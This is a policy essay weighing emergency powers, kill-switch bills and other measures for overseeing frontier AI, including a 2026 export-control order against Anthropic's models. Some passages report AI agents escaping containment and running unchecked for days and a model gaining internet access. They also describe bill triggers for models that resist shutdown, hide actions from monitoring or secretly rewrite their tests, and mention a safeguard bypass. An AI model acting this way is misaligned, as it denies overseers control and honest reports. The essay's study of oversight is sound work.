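If testers found that a model was about to cause serious harm, someone would need legal authority to stop it within hours or days. An emergency power gives an official that authority without a new vote in the legislature. It could take several forms:

- An order to halt training would make the developer stop the run and keep the unfinished weights secure.
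- An order to withdraw a model would make the developer cut off its users.
- An order against hardware would let officials take over a data centre or make its owner switch off the chips.

These orders work only on people whom officials can find and compel. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World's Most Powerful* quotes the objection that an off switch requires a central point of control, which no longer exists once people have copied and modified a model's weights. An emergency order could therefore do little about GLM-5.3, whose weights are public. But most American frontier models run only on computers that their developers own or rent, so an order to the developer could still contain them.

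### What existing laws allow

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the Defense Production Act, export controls and emergency economic powers among the most promising American laws for overseeing frontier AI. It concludes, however, that robust oversight would almost certainly need new legislation.

The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and require companies to accept government orders and fill them first. President Biden used the first of these powers to require the since-abandoned compute reports. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI notes that Congress designed the Act's core powers for steel mills and tank factories. They mainly help a president increase supply, but an emergency order would have to halt an activity. A president might try to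 stop a training run by assigning the developer's chips to other work, but that would require a very broad reading of the Act. Congress also has to keep renewing the Act, and the extension the commentary describes ran only through September 2026.

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Releasing the technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. The department can immediately impose the requirement on a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, without first seeking public comment.

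Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used such powers to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Lawfare dismisses the Act fairly quickly as a basis for compulsory vetting of models.

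None of these laws clearly allows an official to stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home for American customers.

The EU AI Act contains a power written for AI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, or reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed. The Commission may begin with a formal dialogue and make any commitments the developer offers binding. It can fine a developer that disobeys, and the developer can go to the EU courts. The power concerns models on the European market, so although it could keep an American model from European customers, it would probably not stop the developer from training the model or using it in California.

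### The order of June 12

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026. The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

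The two sides disagree about the reason. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. A senior official says in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company's response destroyed the government's trust in Anthropic.

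Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

The letter did not explain the danger, so outsiders had little basis for choosing between these accounts. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable alone protected very little, but the government had tried a milder remedy first if Sacks was right.

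The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted foreigners from every country. The department also had to treat answering a prompt as "releasing" the model, even though users never see the weights or source code and the department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

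The department's best reply is probably that rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. But under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program in machine-readable form is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. The House had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it. Rozenshtein nevertheless considered the framework at least plausible on its face.

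The department had often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that the department's letter worried developers and their customers, who could not tell when the government might intervene again. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to the Commerce Secretary, raised similar questions.

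The government relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 it let some large companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported on June 30 that the Commerce Department had lifted the remaining limits after a review. The models returned on July 1. In July the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the order beforehand and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

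A single letter was therefore enough to take two frontier models off the market for almost three weeks. Officials wanted to close one route to cyberattacks, but they could not target the order that narrowly, and Americans lost the models for every purpose. By its terms, the order even shut out foreign employees at Anthropic who might have helped fix the fault. A power written for AI could have let officials first demand better filters or suspend suspicious accounts.

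### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had begun months earlier. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), but in February it instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of defence supply chains.

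The government uses the Defense Production Act to get goods from suppliers it needs, and the designation to exclude suppliers it distrusts. Officials considered both of these opposite remedies within weeks, so it is hard to believe that they were acting on a settled view of the danger. *Radical Optionality* concluded that the government appeared to be using powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish a domestic company for a lawful position in a contract negotiation.

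The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

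The two rulings do not strictly contradict each other, because they concern different laws. But the appeals court's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every developer can influence the models it builds. A government could use much the same argument against any developer that refused a military demand.

The designation also made the June order look worse. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. Neither fact proves that Commerce officials wanted to punish the company, but they had published no standard for checking whether they were treating it fairly.

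### The objection that tools invite use

Officials who have a power may look for reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock respond to this objection in *Radical Optionality* that it would be short-sighted to prevent bad regulation by leaving regulators incapable. They prefer oversight by elected politicians. They also point out that most of their proposals, such as testing models or protecting whistleblowers, give a government little it could use against its citizens.

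Winter and Bullock do not think this answer works for emergency powers. People who study AI governance long treated such powers as a central concern, because a model that escaped control, or terrorists who used AI to design a pathogen, might require immediate executive action. But a government could use the same powers to entrench itself or punish its opponents, and control of very capable AI would make both easier. Winter and Bullock therefore chose not to recommend expanding the Defense Production Act. They give the Pentagon dispute as their example, because in a real emergency a government might also need to exclude a company from military supply or force it to change a model.

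They suggest a partial remedy: legislators could forbid officials to use AI systems that fail tests of whether they refuse illegal orders. This would make some abuses harder, since a government could not simply replace reluctant staff with software that follows such orders. It would not have prevented the June letter, which did not require AI.

The letter, which came less than eight weeks after the essay, supports Winter and Bullock's distrust of emergency powers but weakens their case for leaving the subject out of their programme. Without a new statute, the government keeps its existing powers, which have few limits suited to AI. Congress can reduce the danger only by narrowing those powers or replacing them with better ones.

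A calculation with invented figures shows how many mistakes a new power could cause before it did more harm than good. Suppose a real emergency has a 1% chance of arising each year, and a prompt order would prevent $100 billion of harm. If the new power raises the chance of such an order from 50% to 70%, it prevents an expected $200 million of harm a year. If a mistaken order costs $2 billion, the power is worth having only if it leads to fewer than one mistake every ten years beyond those officials would have made under older laws. The calculation leaves out damage to democracy, the harm that worries Winter and Bullock most.

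### Dangers that outpace legislation

Supporters of a standing power reply that Congress could not pass a law during an emergency. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) uses OpenAI's escaped agents as its main example, which operated unchecked on the internet for four days. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a model. Four months later it was still in committee, according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

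Lieu wanted Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year. If it doesn't, the new Democratic majorities could take it up in January, but they might need the president's signature. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority, though AI is one of the few subjects the parties might cooperate on.

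The July breach is good evidence that a danger can develop faster than Congress can act, but weaker evidence that an emergency power would have helped. OpenAI did not yet know that the attackers were its own agents, so an official with the authority to shut them down would not have known which company to order to do so. The power is useful only once someone has noticed the problem and told the government, so it depends on incident reports.

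In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht makes a different case for acting early. Leicht argues that with each alarm about a powerful technology, officials overreach, retreat partway after an outcry, and keep some of the new control. Laws passed late in a crisis tend to give the executive more power, and Leicht's example is the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in a hurry after the September 11 attacks. Leicht would therefore prefer an imperfect bill soon to a better one later, provided that it spread authority among civilian agencies, Congress and outside evaluators.

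The risk of passing a law early is that a later president with worse motives would inherit it. The June order makes this a weaker reason to wait, because such a president could already do a good deal with export controls.

### Triggers and the two ways to be wrong

A government can decide in advance when it will act by making an if-then commitment, a rule that takes effect only if a stated condition (the trigger) is met. For example, a law might require that if a model escapes its developer's control, the developer must suspend it until an outside evaluator has found the cause. Legislators can agree on such a rule even while they disagree about how likely the trigger is.

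Any trigger can lead to two errors. Officials may stop a harmless model, or leave a dangerous one running. If stopping a harmless model costs C, and failing to stop a dangerous one costs L more than stopping it would, an order is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous is above

C / (C + L)

Suppose L is $38 billion and suspending a harmless model for one month costs $2 billion. Officials should suspend a model if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. If they can suspend it for a week at a cost of $500 million, and use the week to find out whether to continue, the threshold falls to 1.3%. For a six-month order that costs $12 billion, it rises to 24%. Officials can therefore justify a short order on weak evidence, but should require much stronger evidence to extend it.

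According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, would require only a preliminary judgement. A final order, lasting up to 90 days, would require a written finding that the model presented such a risk, and each renewal would require a new finding.

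This trigger lets officials act before anyone gets hurt, but it depends heavily on their judgement. The bill took its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word from California's SB 53, where the definition determines what developers must disclose. A vague definition does more damage in a law that can stop a company's business than in one that requires disclosure.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an order could follow if a model interfered with a shutdown, hid its actions from monitoring, or did something unintended that killed ten people or caused $100 million in damage. An order could also follow a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

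The loss-of-control trigger seems too broad. A coding agent that passed its tests by secretly rewriting them would arguably meet it, although nobody would want the Department of Homeland Security to shut down a widely used model for that. The bill reduces this problem by requiring any order to be proportionate.

The bill is too narrow in another way, because officials could act only after an incident, and incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company would have good reason to read that phrase broadly.

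Test scores could also be triggers, and would give earlier warning than incidents. But scores as imprecise as METR's time horizons would work better as triggers for an investigation within a set number of days than for an automatic ban.

### Whether companies use the options they prepare

AI companies tried if-then commitments before governments did. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that organisers of a public statement against Anthropic later cited that decision.

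A company that pauses alone loses customers and investment while its rivals continue, and it loses more as competition tightens. Anthropic had also written its own rule, so it could remove it without asking anyone. Its case is fairly strong evidence against relying on voluntary triggers, but weaker evidence against relying on laws, which bind competitors at the same time. Legislatures can also change their minds, as Colorado's did before its AI Act took effect, but they have to do so in public and by a vote.

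OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In August it had announced a two-week pause of some training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026).

These pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt its most valuable work without collapsing. But both were short, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. The September pause also followed a failure at the company. A government might need a developer to stop for six months because of a danger no one has yet seen, and an 11-day pause is weak evidence about whether the developer would do so.

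OpenAI has since made stopping easier. It now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to maintain a similar ability for the models they sell. This is a good example of a modest early measure, because engineers can build and test the system before an emergency, and an order then takes effect before a model can do much more. But having the system does not make anyone more likely to give the order. OpenAI published its account of the system after the September pause, so the pause is not evidence that companies able to stop quickly are more willing to do so.

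A government's willingness to act (u in the formula) depends partly on public opinion. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a September poll in which half of American adults said that AI development should pause. That support may fade once a pause takes away tools that people use at work. The June order suggests that American officials will act against a single company on disputed evidence, but it is not yet clear whether they would stop the whole industry, including companies they like.

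### Comparing the safeguards

The bills and existing powers protect developers in different ways:

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Undisclosed security concern | An incident that has happened | Imminent catastrophic risk | Breach of the Act or serious systemic risk |
| What officials can stop | Access by foreign nationals | Models in use, but not training | Training, release and internal use | Supply to the EU market |
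| Time limit | None announced | None | 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | None fixed |
| Challenge | Lawsuit | Appeal to the department, then a federal court | Hearing within the department; no court can block a provisional order | EU courts |
| Status | Lifted | In committee | Not yet law | In force |

Court review has so far been too slow to help with short orders. A legal technology company sued over the June order 11 days after it began, and the government lifted the order a week later. The supply-chain case took seven months to reach a ruling on appeal. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. No reply within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court, but a ruling might take months. Courts are still useful against designations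 that last for years, and officials may write more careful orders if they expect a judge to read them.

Expiry dates protect a company sooner, because an order ends unless officials act. The FRONTIER Act has them, unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, but its 45 days is long for an order that no court can block. The whole June episode was more than three weeks shorter than that. A first period of about ten days, followed by a hearing before someone outside the department, would leave time to contain a dangerous model and would do much less harm when officials were wrong.

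Narrow orders do less harm, whether they are justified or mistaken. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to name the model, describe the source of the risk and state what the developer must do to get the order lifted. After the June letter, by contrast, Anthropic had to guess what the government wanted. The AI Kill Switch Act also requires officials to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or disabling one ability, and whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

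A published trigger makes it easier to see when officials treat companies differently. If the Commerce Department had announced what level of hacking skill would trigger withdrawal, anyone could have asked why Fable 5 met it and GPT-5.5 did not. Officials could still keep the exact test questions secret.

Congress could also divide the decision between two bodies. Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model after an outside assessment found unacceptable risks. An official who wanted to punish a company would then need evaluators to support a false finding. The assessment would take time, so in a real emergency it might have to come after the first order.

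These limits would achieve little if officials could avoid them by using another law. The FRONTIER Act rules out other federal orders only when they are based on imminent catastrophic risk. The June letter cited national security and foreign military intelligence, so a future Commerce Secretary could try to send the same letter even after the Act passed. To prevent that, Congress would also have to say whether using a model from abroad counts as an export.

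## Which measures would be worth having if the risk turned out low

Suppose that by 2040 no government has needed to restrict frontier AI. A chip register may still have been reasonable given what officials knew when they set it up. It may also have been worth its cost for other reasons, such as helping to catch smugglers. A measure can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

A family that pays for fire insurance for 30 years without a fire has lost money, but few people would call the policy a mistake. New wiring also protects against fire, but the family may want it even if fire were not a concern, because the old wiring can't run a modern kitchen.

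When p, the chance of needing the restriction, is zero, the expected saving from a cheaper restriction drops out of the formula for V. This leaves b − c − m, the other benefits minus the cost of keeping the measure and the expected cost of misuse. In the worked example, V is 6 when p is 10% and −9 when p is zero. A government that adopted the measure and never needed the restriction would lose 9, even though its decision was right at the time. With a 10% chance of needing the restriction, this is the most likely outcome, so the loss would be only weak evidence that the original estimate was wrong.

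Central bankers accept this kind of loss. Yohe quotes Alan Greenspan comparing two policies. One works best if the Federal Reserve's model of the economy is right but could do serious damage if the model is wrong. The other works slightly less well but does little harm either way. Greenspan described some of the Fed's decisions as "insurance against especially adverse outcomes".

A measure that is worth its cost even if the risk turns out low is politically easier to keep. A finance minister looking for savings will find it harder to cut an office that catches smugglers every month than one that has spent ten years preparing for something that hasn't happened.

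### The origin of "no regrets"

The same argument arose in climate policy in 1989. On January 30, US Secretary of State James Baker told an international panel that the world could "probably not afford to wait until all the uncertainties have been resolved". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Act Quickly on Global Warming, Baker Asks*, he called for immediate attention to energy conservation, reforestation and cuts in harmful emissions. *Je ne fais rein pour regretter…*, a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, links the speech to the phrase "no regrets", meaning measures that people would take anyway for their other benefits. *A "No Regrets" Environmental Policy* (Gray and Rivkin, 1991) set out the Bush administration's environmental proposals under that name.

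The idea could limit action as well as encourage it, because a government that adopts only measures that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out low will reject any that are worthwhile only as insurance. All Our Yesterdays reports that the same administration threatened to stay away from the Rio summit if the agreement there included targets and timetables for rich countries' emissions.

In its 1995 *Summary for Policymakers*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defined no-regrets measures more strictly, as those whose benefits at least equal their cost to society, not counting the benefit to the climate. The panel estimated that countries could improve energy efficiency by perhaps 10% to 30% beyond existing trends, over two to three decades, at no net cost. It also gave reasons to go beyond no-regrets measures, including the risk of damage and people's dislike of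 risk.

Economists disputed whether such free gains exist, because if saving energy pays, people should already be doing it. The IPCC's *No Regrets Options*, from its 2001 report, answers that the gains depend on markets or institutions working badly, for example because buyers lack information. A policy to correct the failure must also cost less than the correction is worth. Economic models that assume an efficient economy therefore rule out free gains.

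Anyone who calls an AI measure no-regret should be able to explain why developers haven't already adopted it. Even if sharing incident reports prevents accidents, developers plausibly hold back because the company that reports an accident faces embarrassment and lawsuits, while its competitors get most of the benefit of learning from it.

### Three kinds of low risk

The answer for a particular measure also depends on why the risk turned out low.

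*Radical Optionality* concedes that its policies would "mostly be redundant" if AI progress levelled off and it became clear that transformative systems were not coming. That is about right for a licensing office, but incident reporting would still be useful, because GLM-5.3 and other models that can build working cyberattacks would still exist even if progress stalled at the end of 2026.

Capable systems might instead turn out to be well behaved, doing what their developers intend without deceiving anyone. Accidents would become rare, so people would learn less from incident reports. People could still misuse the models, and a government that wanted to abuse its powers would find very capable, obedient AI useful. It would also be hard to know that the systems were well behaved. METR rated the risk from Anthropic's models as low mainly because the models were weak, so someone would have to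 keep testing stronger ones before a government could safely relax.

AI might instead do a good deal of harm that ordinary defences contain. Criminals would use it to break into computers, but software companies would use it to find and fix flaws first, and courts and insurers would deal with much of the remaining harm. Incident reporting would be most useful in this case, because accidents would be frequent and people could act on the lessons.

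The closest thing to an existing test of AI measures across several futures is *AI Preparedness*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. Evaluators started with more than forty policies for Europe and kept twenty that they expected to do well across five futures, including a plateau in AI progress. They rated AI expertise in government as valuable even in a plateau, though less would be at stake. Systems to verify where and how people use AI chips would be in less demand in that future, but CFG argues that a quiet period is a good time to build them.

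That last argument doesn't make chip verification a no-regret measure. Being ready is useful only if the quiet period might end, so readiness is a benefit of hedging, and the test at p = 0 leaves such benefits out. The ratings are also the evaluators' judgements, and none of the twenty policies creates a licensing office or an emergency power to stop models.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have given the fullest account of a world in which ordinary defences work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say they expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and people to remain in control of it.

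Narayanan and Kapoor reject the kind of calculation that V requires. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. We have no comparable past events or precise model for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They would instead choose policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out wrong.

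They therefore prioritize reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to take a shock and keep working. One way to reduce uncertainty is to pay for research on how criminals actually use AI, about which people know surprisingly little. They describe many policies as "no regret", including transparency rules, technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

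They oppose what they call nonproliferation, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls on hardware, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open weights. They argue that such policies would concentrate AI in a few companies, and that a flaw in one model could then expose every product built on it, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on keeping dangerous models scarce would also have few other defences if someone leaked the weights.

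Narayanan and Kapoor don't think compromise can settle which measures to adopt, because some measures help in one future and do harm in another. Open models spread defensive tools widely if AI is a normal technology, but would make a superhuman system harder to contain. They recommend cautiously promoting open models for now, while staying ready to change that policy.

The less divisive measures have support from people with very different expectations of AI. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI soon automates its own research and becomes superhuman, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts far less dramatic change. In November 2025, the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, supporting transparency about safety measures, independent audits, stronger whistleblower protection and government expertise. This is good evidence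 that support for these measures doesn't depend on one view of the danger.

The agreement is weaker evidence that the measures would repay their costs. Neither side estimated costs. Both also expect AI to matter at least as much as the internet, so their agreement is little evidence of what the measures would be worth if AI disappoints. Narayanan and Kapoor also use "no regret" more loosely than the IPCC did, to mean that a measure helps whatever happens. A testing office could help a little in every future and still cost more than the help was worth.

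*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, objects to other parts of the essay. It argues against giving some risks low priority because they are "speculative", and against delaying preparation for risks that aren't immediate. This is a strong objection to adopting only no-regret measures, because a government that does so won't spend money on a danger solely on the grounds that it would be terrible.

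In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 follow-up published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan are less critical of some restrictions. They call chip export controls a modest intervention, though they think the controls can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by only a few months. They also accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They warn that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk from AI-assisted hackers unless someone pays to protect them.

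The essay also explains why governments neglect measures that almost everyone supports. Resilience requires funding from a legislature and cooperation among many agencies and local bodies, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. The IPCC said no-regrets gains depend on this kind of institutional failure, but the failure also makes those gains hard to achieve.

### Each measure without the danger

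**Compute reporting** would probably lose a little money. On the high estimate used earlier, it costs companies and officials $18 million a year. Planners could use the reports to forecast electricity demand, and competition authorities could see who controls the most computing power, but both can already get much of this information from grid applications and published estimates. A government could nearly eliminate the loss by adding one line about training compute to forms that developers already file.

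**Incident reporting** is more likely to pay for itself. Nobody has measured how many AI accidents it prevents, so the best available test is a break-even calculation. If reporting costs $20 million a year and a typical breach does $10 million of damage, it has to prevent two breaches a year. That seems achievable, given the containment failures of summer 2026. A prompt report of the RubyGems attack, for example, might have led other developers to check their own sandboxes. But if AI systems became well behaved, there might be fewer than two breaches a year to prevent.

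Whistleblower protection has even less to repay, because it costs honest companies so little.

**Chip tracking** helps to enforce export controls, whatever happens with AI risk. If the whole system costs $50 million a year and keeps 75,000 chips a year from smugglers, the guess used earlier, it breaks even when stopping one chip is worth about $670. The $50 million is four times the highest published estimate for the landmark servers, to allow for investigations. The break-even value is less than 2% of the price of the chips that reached Russia through India, which cost around $37,500 each.

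But better enforcement is a benefit only if the export controls are a good idea. Someone who thinks the controls mostly drive customers to Chinese chipmakers should count it as a further drawback. Chip tracking is therefore a no-regret measure for people who support the controls, and a hedge at best for those who don't. A stall in AI progress would probably also weaken the case for tracking, because it would give Chinese factories time to catch up.

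**Evaluation capacity** is the most expensive of the measures, at $100 million a year under the proposal for CAISI. Governments buy a lot of AI, and they sometimes buy badly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot, evidently not tested adequately, that told businesses to break the law. If federal agencies spent $5 billion a year on AI (an invented figure) and in-house testers saved 2% of that, the savings would cover CAISI's whole budget.

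Expertise also helps officials ask sensible questions. CFG describes a report on AI and public values that the Dutch government commissioned from an advisory council. The 500-page report took three and a half years to write. It came out before ChatGPT and did not mention large language models, the kind of AI that ChatGPT runs on.

These benefits don't justify everything an evaluation office does. A city that wants to check a chatbot doesn't need a secure laboratory for testing cyberweapons. That laboratory would still be useful if attacks were frequent but manageable, because defenders could use its tests to decide which weaknesses to fix first. If AI stalled, a government could keep the advisers and shrink the laboratory.

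**Licensing capacity** has almost no other use. An AI licensing office with no licences to issue would only signal to companies that rules might come one day. Supporters of licensing capacity might point to small drones, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as a case where regulation helped a technology spread. The numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose quickly after the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules in 2016, but those rules were in force and defined what people were allowed to do.

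A dormant office restricts nobody, but it makes later restrictions easier to impose, a drawback that is hard to put in dollars. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they give licences for AI models as an example of such a restriction. They add in a follow-up that demands for control are likely to keep growing unless those who make them say where they would stop. A government could limit both this drawback and the expense by having a few lawyers draft the procedures and leaving the office unstaffed.

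**Emergency powers** would be the least worth having. If there is no real danger, every emergency order is a mistake. If a mistaken order costs $2 billion, as in the earlier calculation, a new power that leads to one extra order every 20 years costs an average of $100 million a year and has no benefit.

The result could be different for a law that replaced older powers instead of adding to them. Suppose existing export controls would lead to one mistaken order every ten years, at a cost averaging $200 million a year, and a new law with short time limits and a published trigger would halve the damage. The new law would save $100 million a year even if AI were perfectly safe. But it would have to stop officials from using the older powers in the same way, which the FRONTIER Act does not do.

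The table gives the results for all the candidates. The figures for CAISI and the landmark servers come from published sources. Costs marked with an asterisk are judgements, as is everything in the last four columns.

| Measure | Cost to keep, per year | Expected misuse | Pays if AI stalls? | Pays if AI is well behaved? | Pays if defences contain the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | $18 million* | Low | No | Roughly even | Roughly even |
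| Incident reporting | $20 million* | Low | Probably | Doubtful | Yes |
| Chip tracking | $50 million*, including up to $12.5 million for landmarks | Moderate | Doubtful | Yes, if export controls are worthwhile | Yes, if export controls are worthwhile |
| Evaluation capacity | $100 million | Low | In part | In part | Yes |
| Licensing capacity, on paper only | $3 million* | Moderate | No | No | No |
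| Emergency power added to existing ones | Almost nothing* | High | No | No | No |
| Emergency power that replaces existing ones | Almost nothing* | Lower than today | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps |

### Choosing what does tolerably well in many futures

A government that adopted only the measures worth having even if the risk is low would have good information but no authority to act on it. It needs a way to decide how much more to do when nobody agrees how high the risk is.

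Lempert and Schlesinger proposed a method for this in *Robust Strategies for Abating Climate Change* (2000). They argue against looking for a single best policy, although Schlesinger later helped calculate the $10 carbon tax described at the start. They say that people with different interests will never accept the same set of probabilities, and that a policy designed for one set can fail badly when something unexpected happens.

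Their alternative is to simulate many plausible futures and measure each strategy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best possible choice would have done. They then look for a strategy whose expected regret is never large compared with that of the alternatives, whichever probabilities one assigns to the futures.

They tried this on three climate strategies. One made no early cuts in emissions and another held global emissions near their 1990 level. The third, an adaptive strategy, started between the two and sped up cuts if damage rose or cutting emissions became cheap. The adaptive strategy did better on average unless forecasts were about 95% accurate.

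Lempert and Schlesinger concluded that society should prepare both for a future that needs very large emissions cuts and for one that doesn't. They thought building the capacity to monitor the climate and regulate emissions, while encouraging cleaner technology, would do at least as well in the long run as meeting near-term targets. Their approach is a closer precedent for preparing to restrict AI than a carbon tax, since most of its benefit comes from being able to act later. But their adaptive strategy responds to the evidence as planned, and a real government might not.

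A small version of the method, with invented figures, shows how it can change the ranking. A government can prepare nothing, adopt only measures that repay themselves, or adopt a full package that includes an emergency power. The self-repaying measures gain 1 overall, and the full package costs 6 before any misuse. If danger comes and the government acts, the restriction costs 500 without preparation, 450 with the self-repaying measures and 200 with the full package. If officials abuse the emergency power, they do 300 of harm. The table shows the regret in each future:

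| Strategy | No danger | Danger, and the government acts | No danger, but officials abuse the power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prepare nothing | 1 | 294 | 1 |
| Self-repaying measures only | 0 | 243 | 0 |
| Full package | 7 | 0 | 307 |

The full package has the lowest expected cost, at 19, compared with 21.5 for the self-repaying measures and 25 for no preparation. These figures assume a 5% chance of a danger on which the government acts and a 1% chance of abuse. They leave out dangers on which the government fails to act, since those do the same harm in all three cases. Someone who wants to minimise the worst possible regret would choose the self-repaying measures instead, because the full package's regret could reach 307.

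Limits on the emergency power can reverse this. If expiry dates and independent review halved the harm from abuse, the full package's worst regret would fall to 157, and it would be the best choice by either method. It would also clearly be the best choice if the analyst left abuse out of the table. People can therefore still disagree about which futures to include, even though the method doesn't require them to agree on probabilities.

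Lempert and Schlesinger's approach favours incident reporting and evaluation more strongly than the test at p = 0 does. They want every strategy to have signposts, or observations that warn a government to change course, and these two measures would supply most of them for AI. Chip tracking and a licensing procedure on paper also do fairly well, because a government that never needs them loses little. An emergency power without limits ranks last.

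Lempert and Schlesinger also found a trade-off between early action and the strength of evidence a government should wait for. A planner who makes smaller emissions cuts now can compensate by responding sooner to signs of damage, before being sure they are real. By the same reasoning, a government that leaves frontier AI unrestricted today would have to be willing to act later on evidence that is still disputed.
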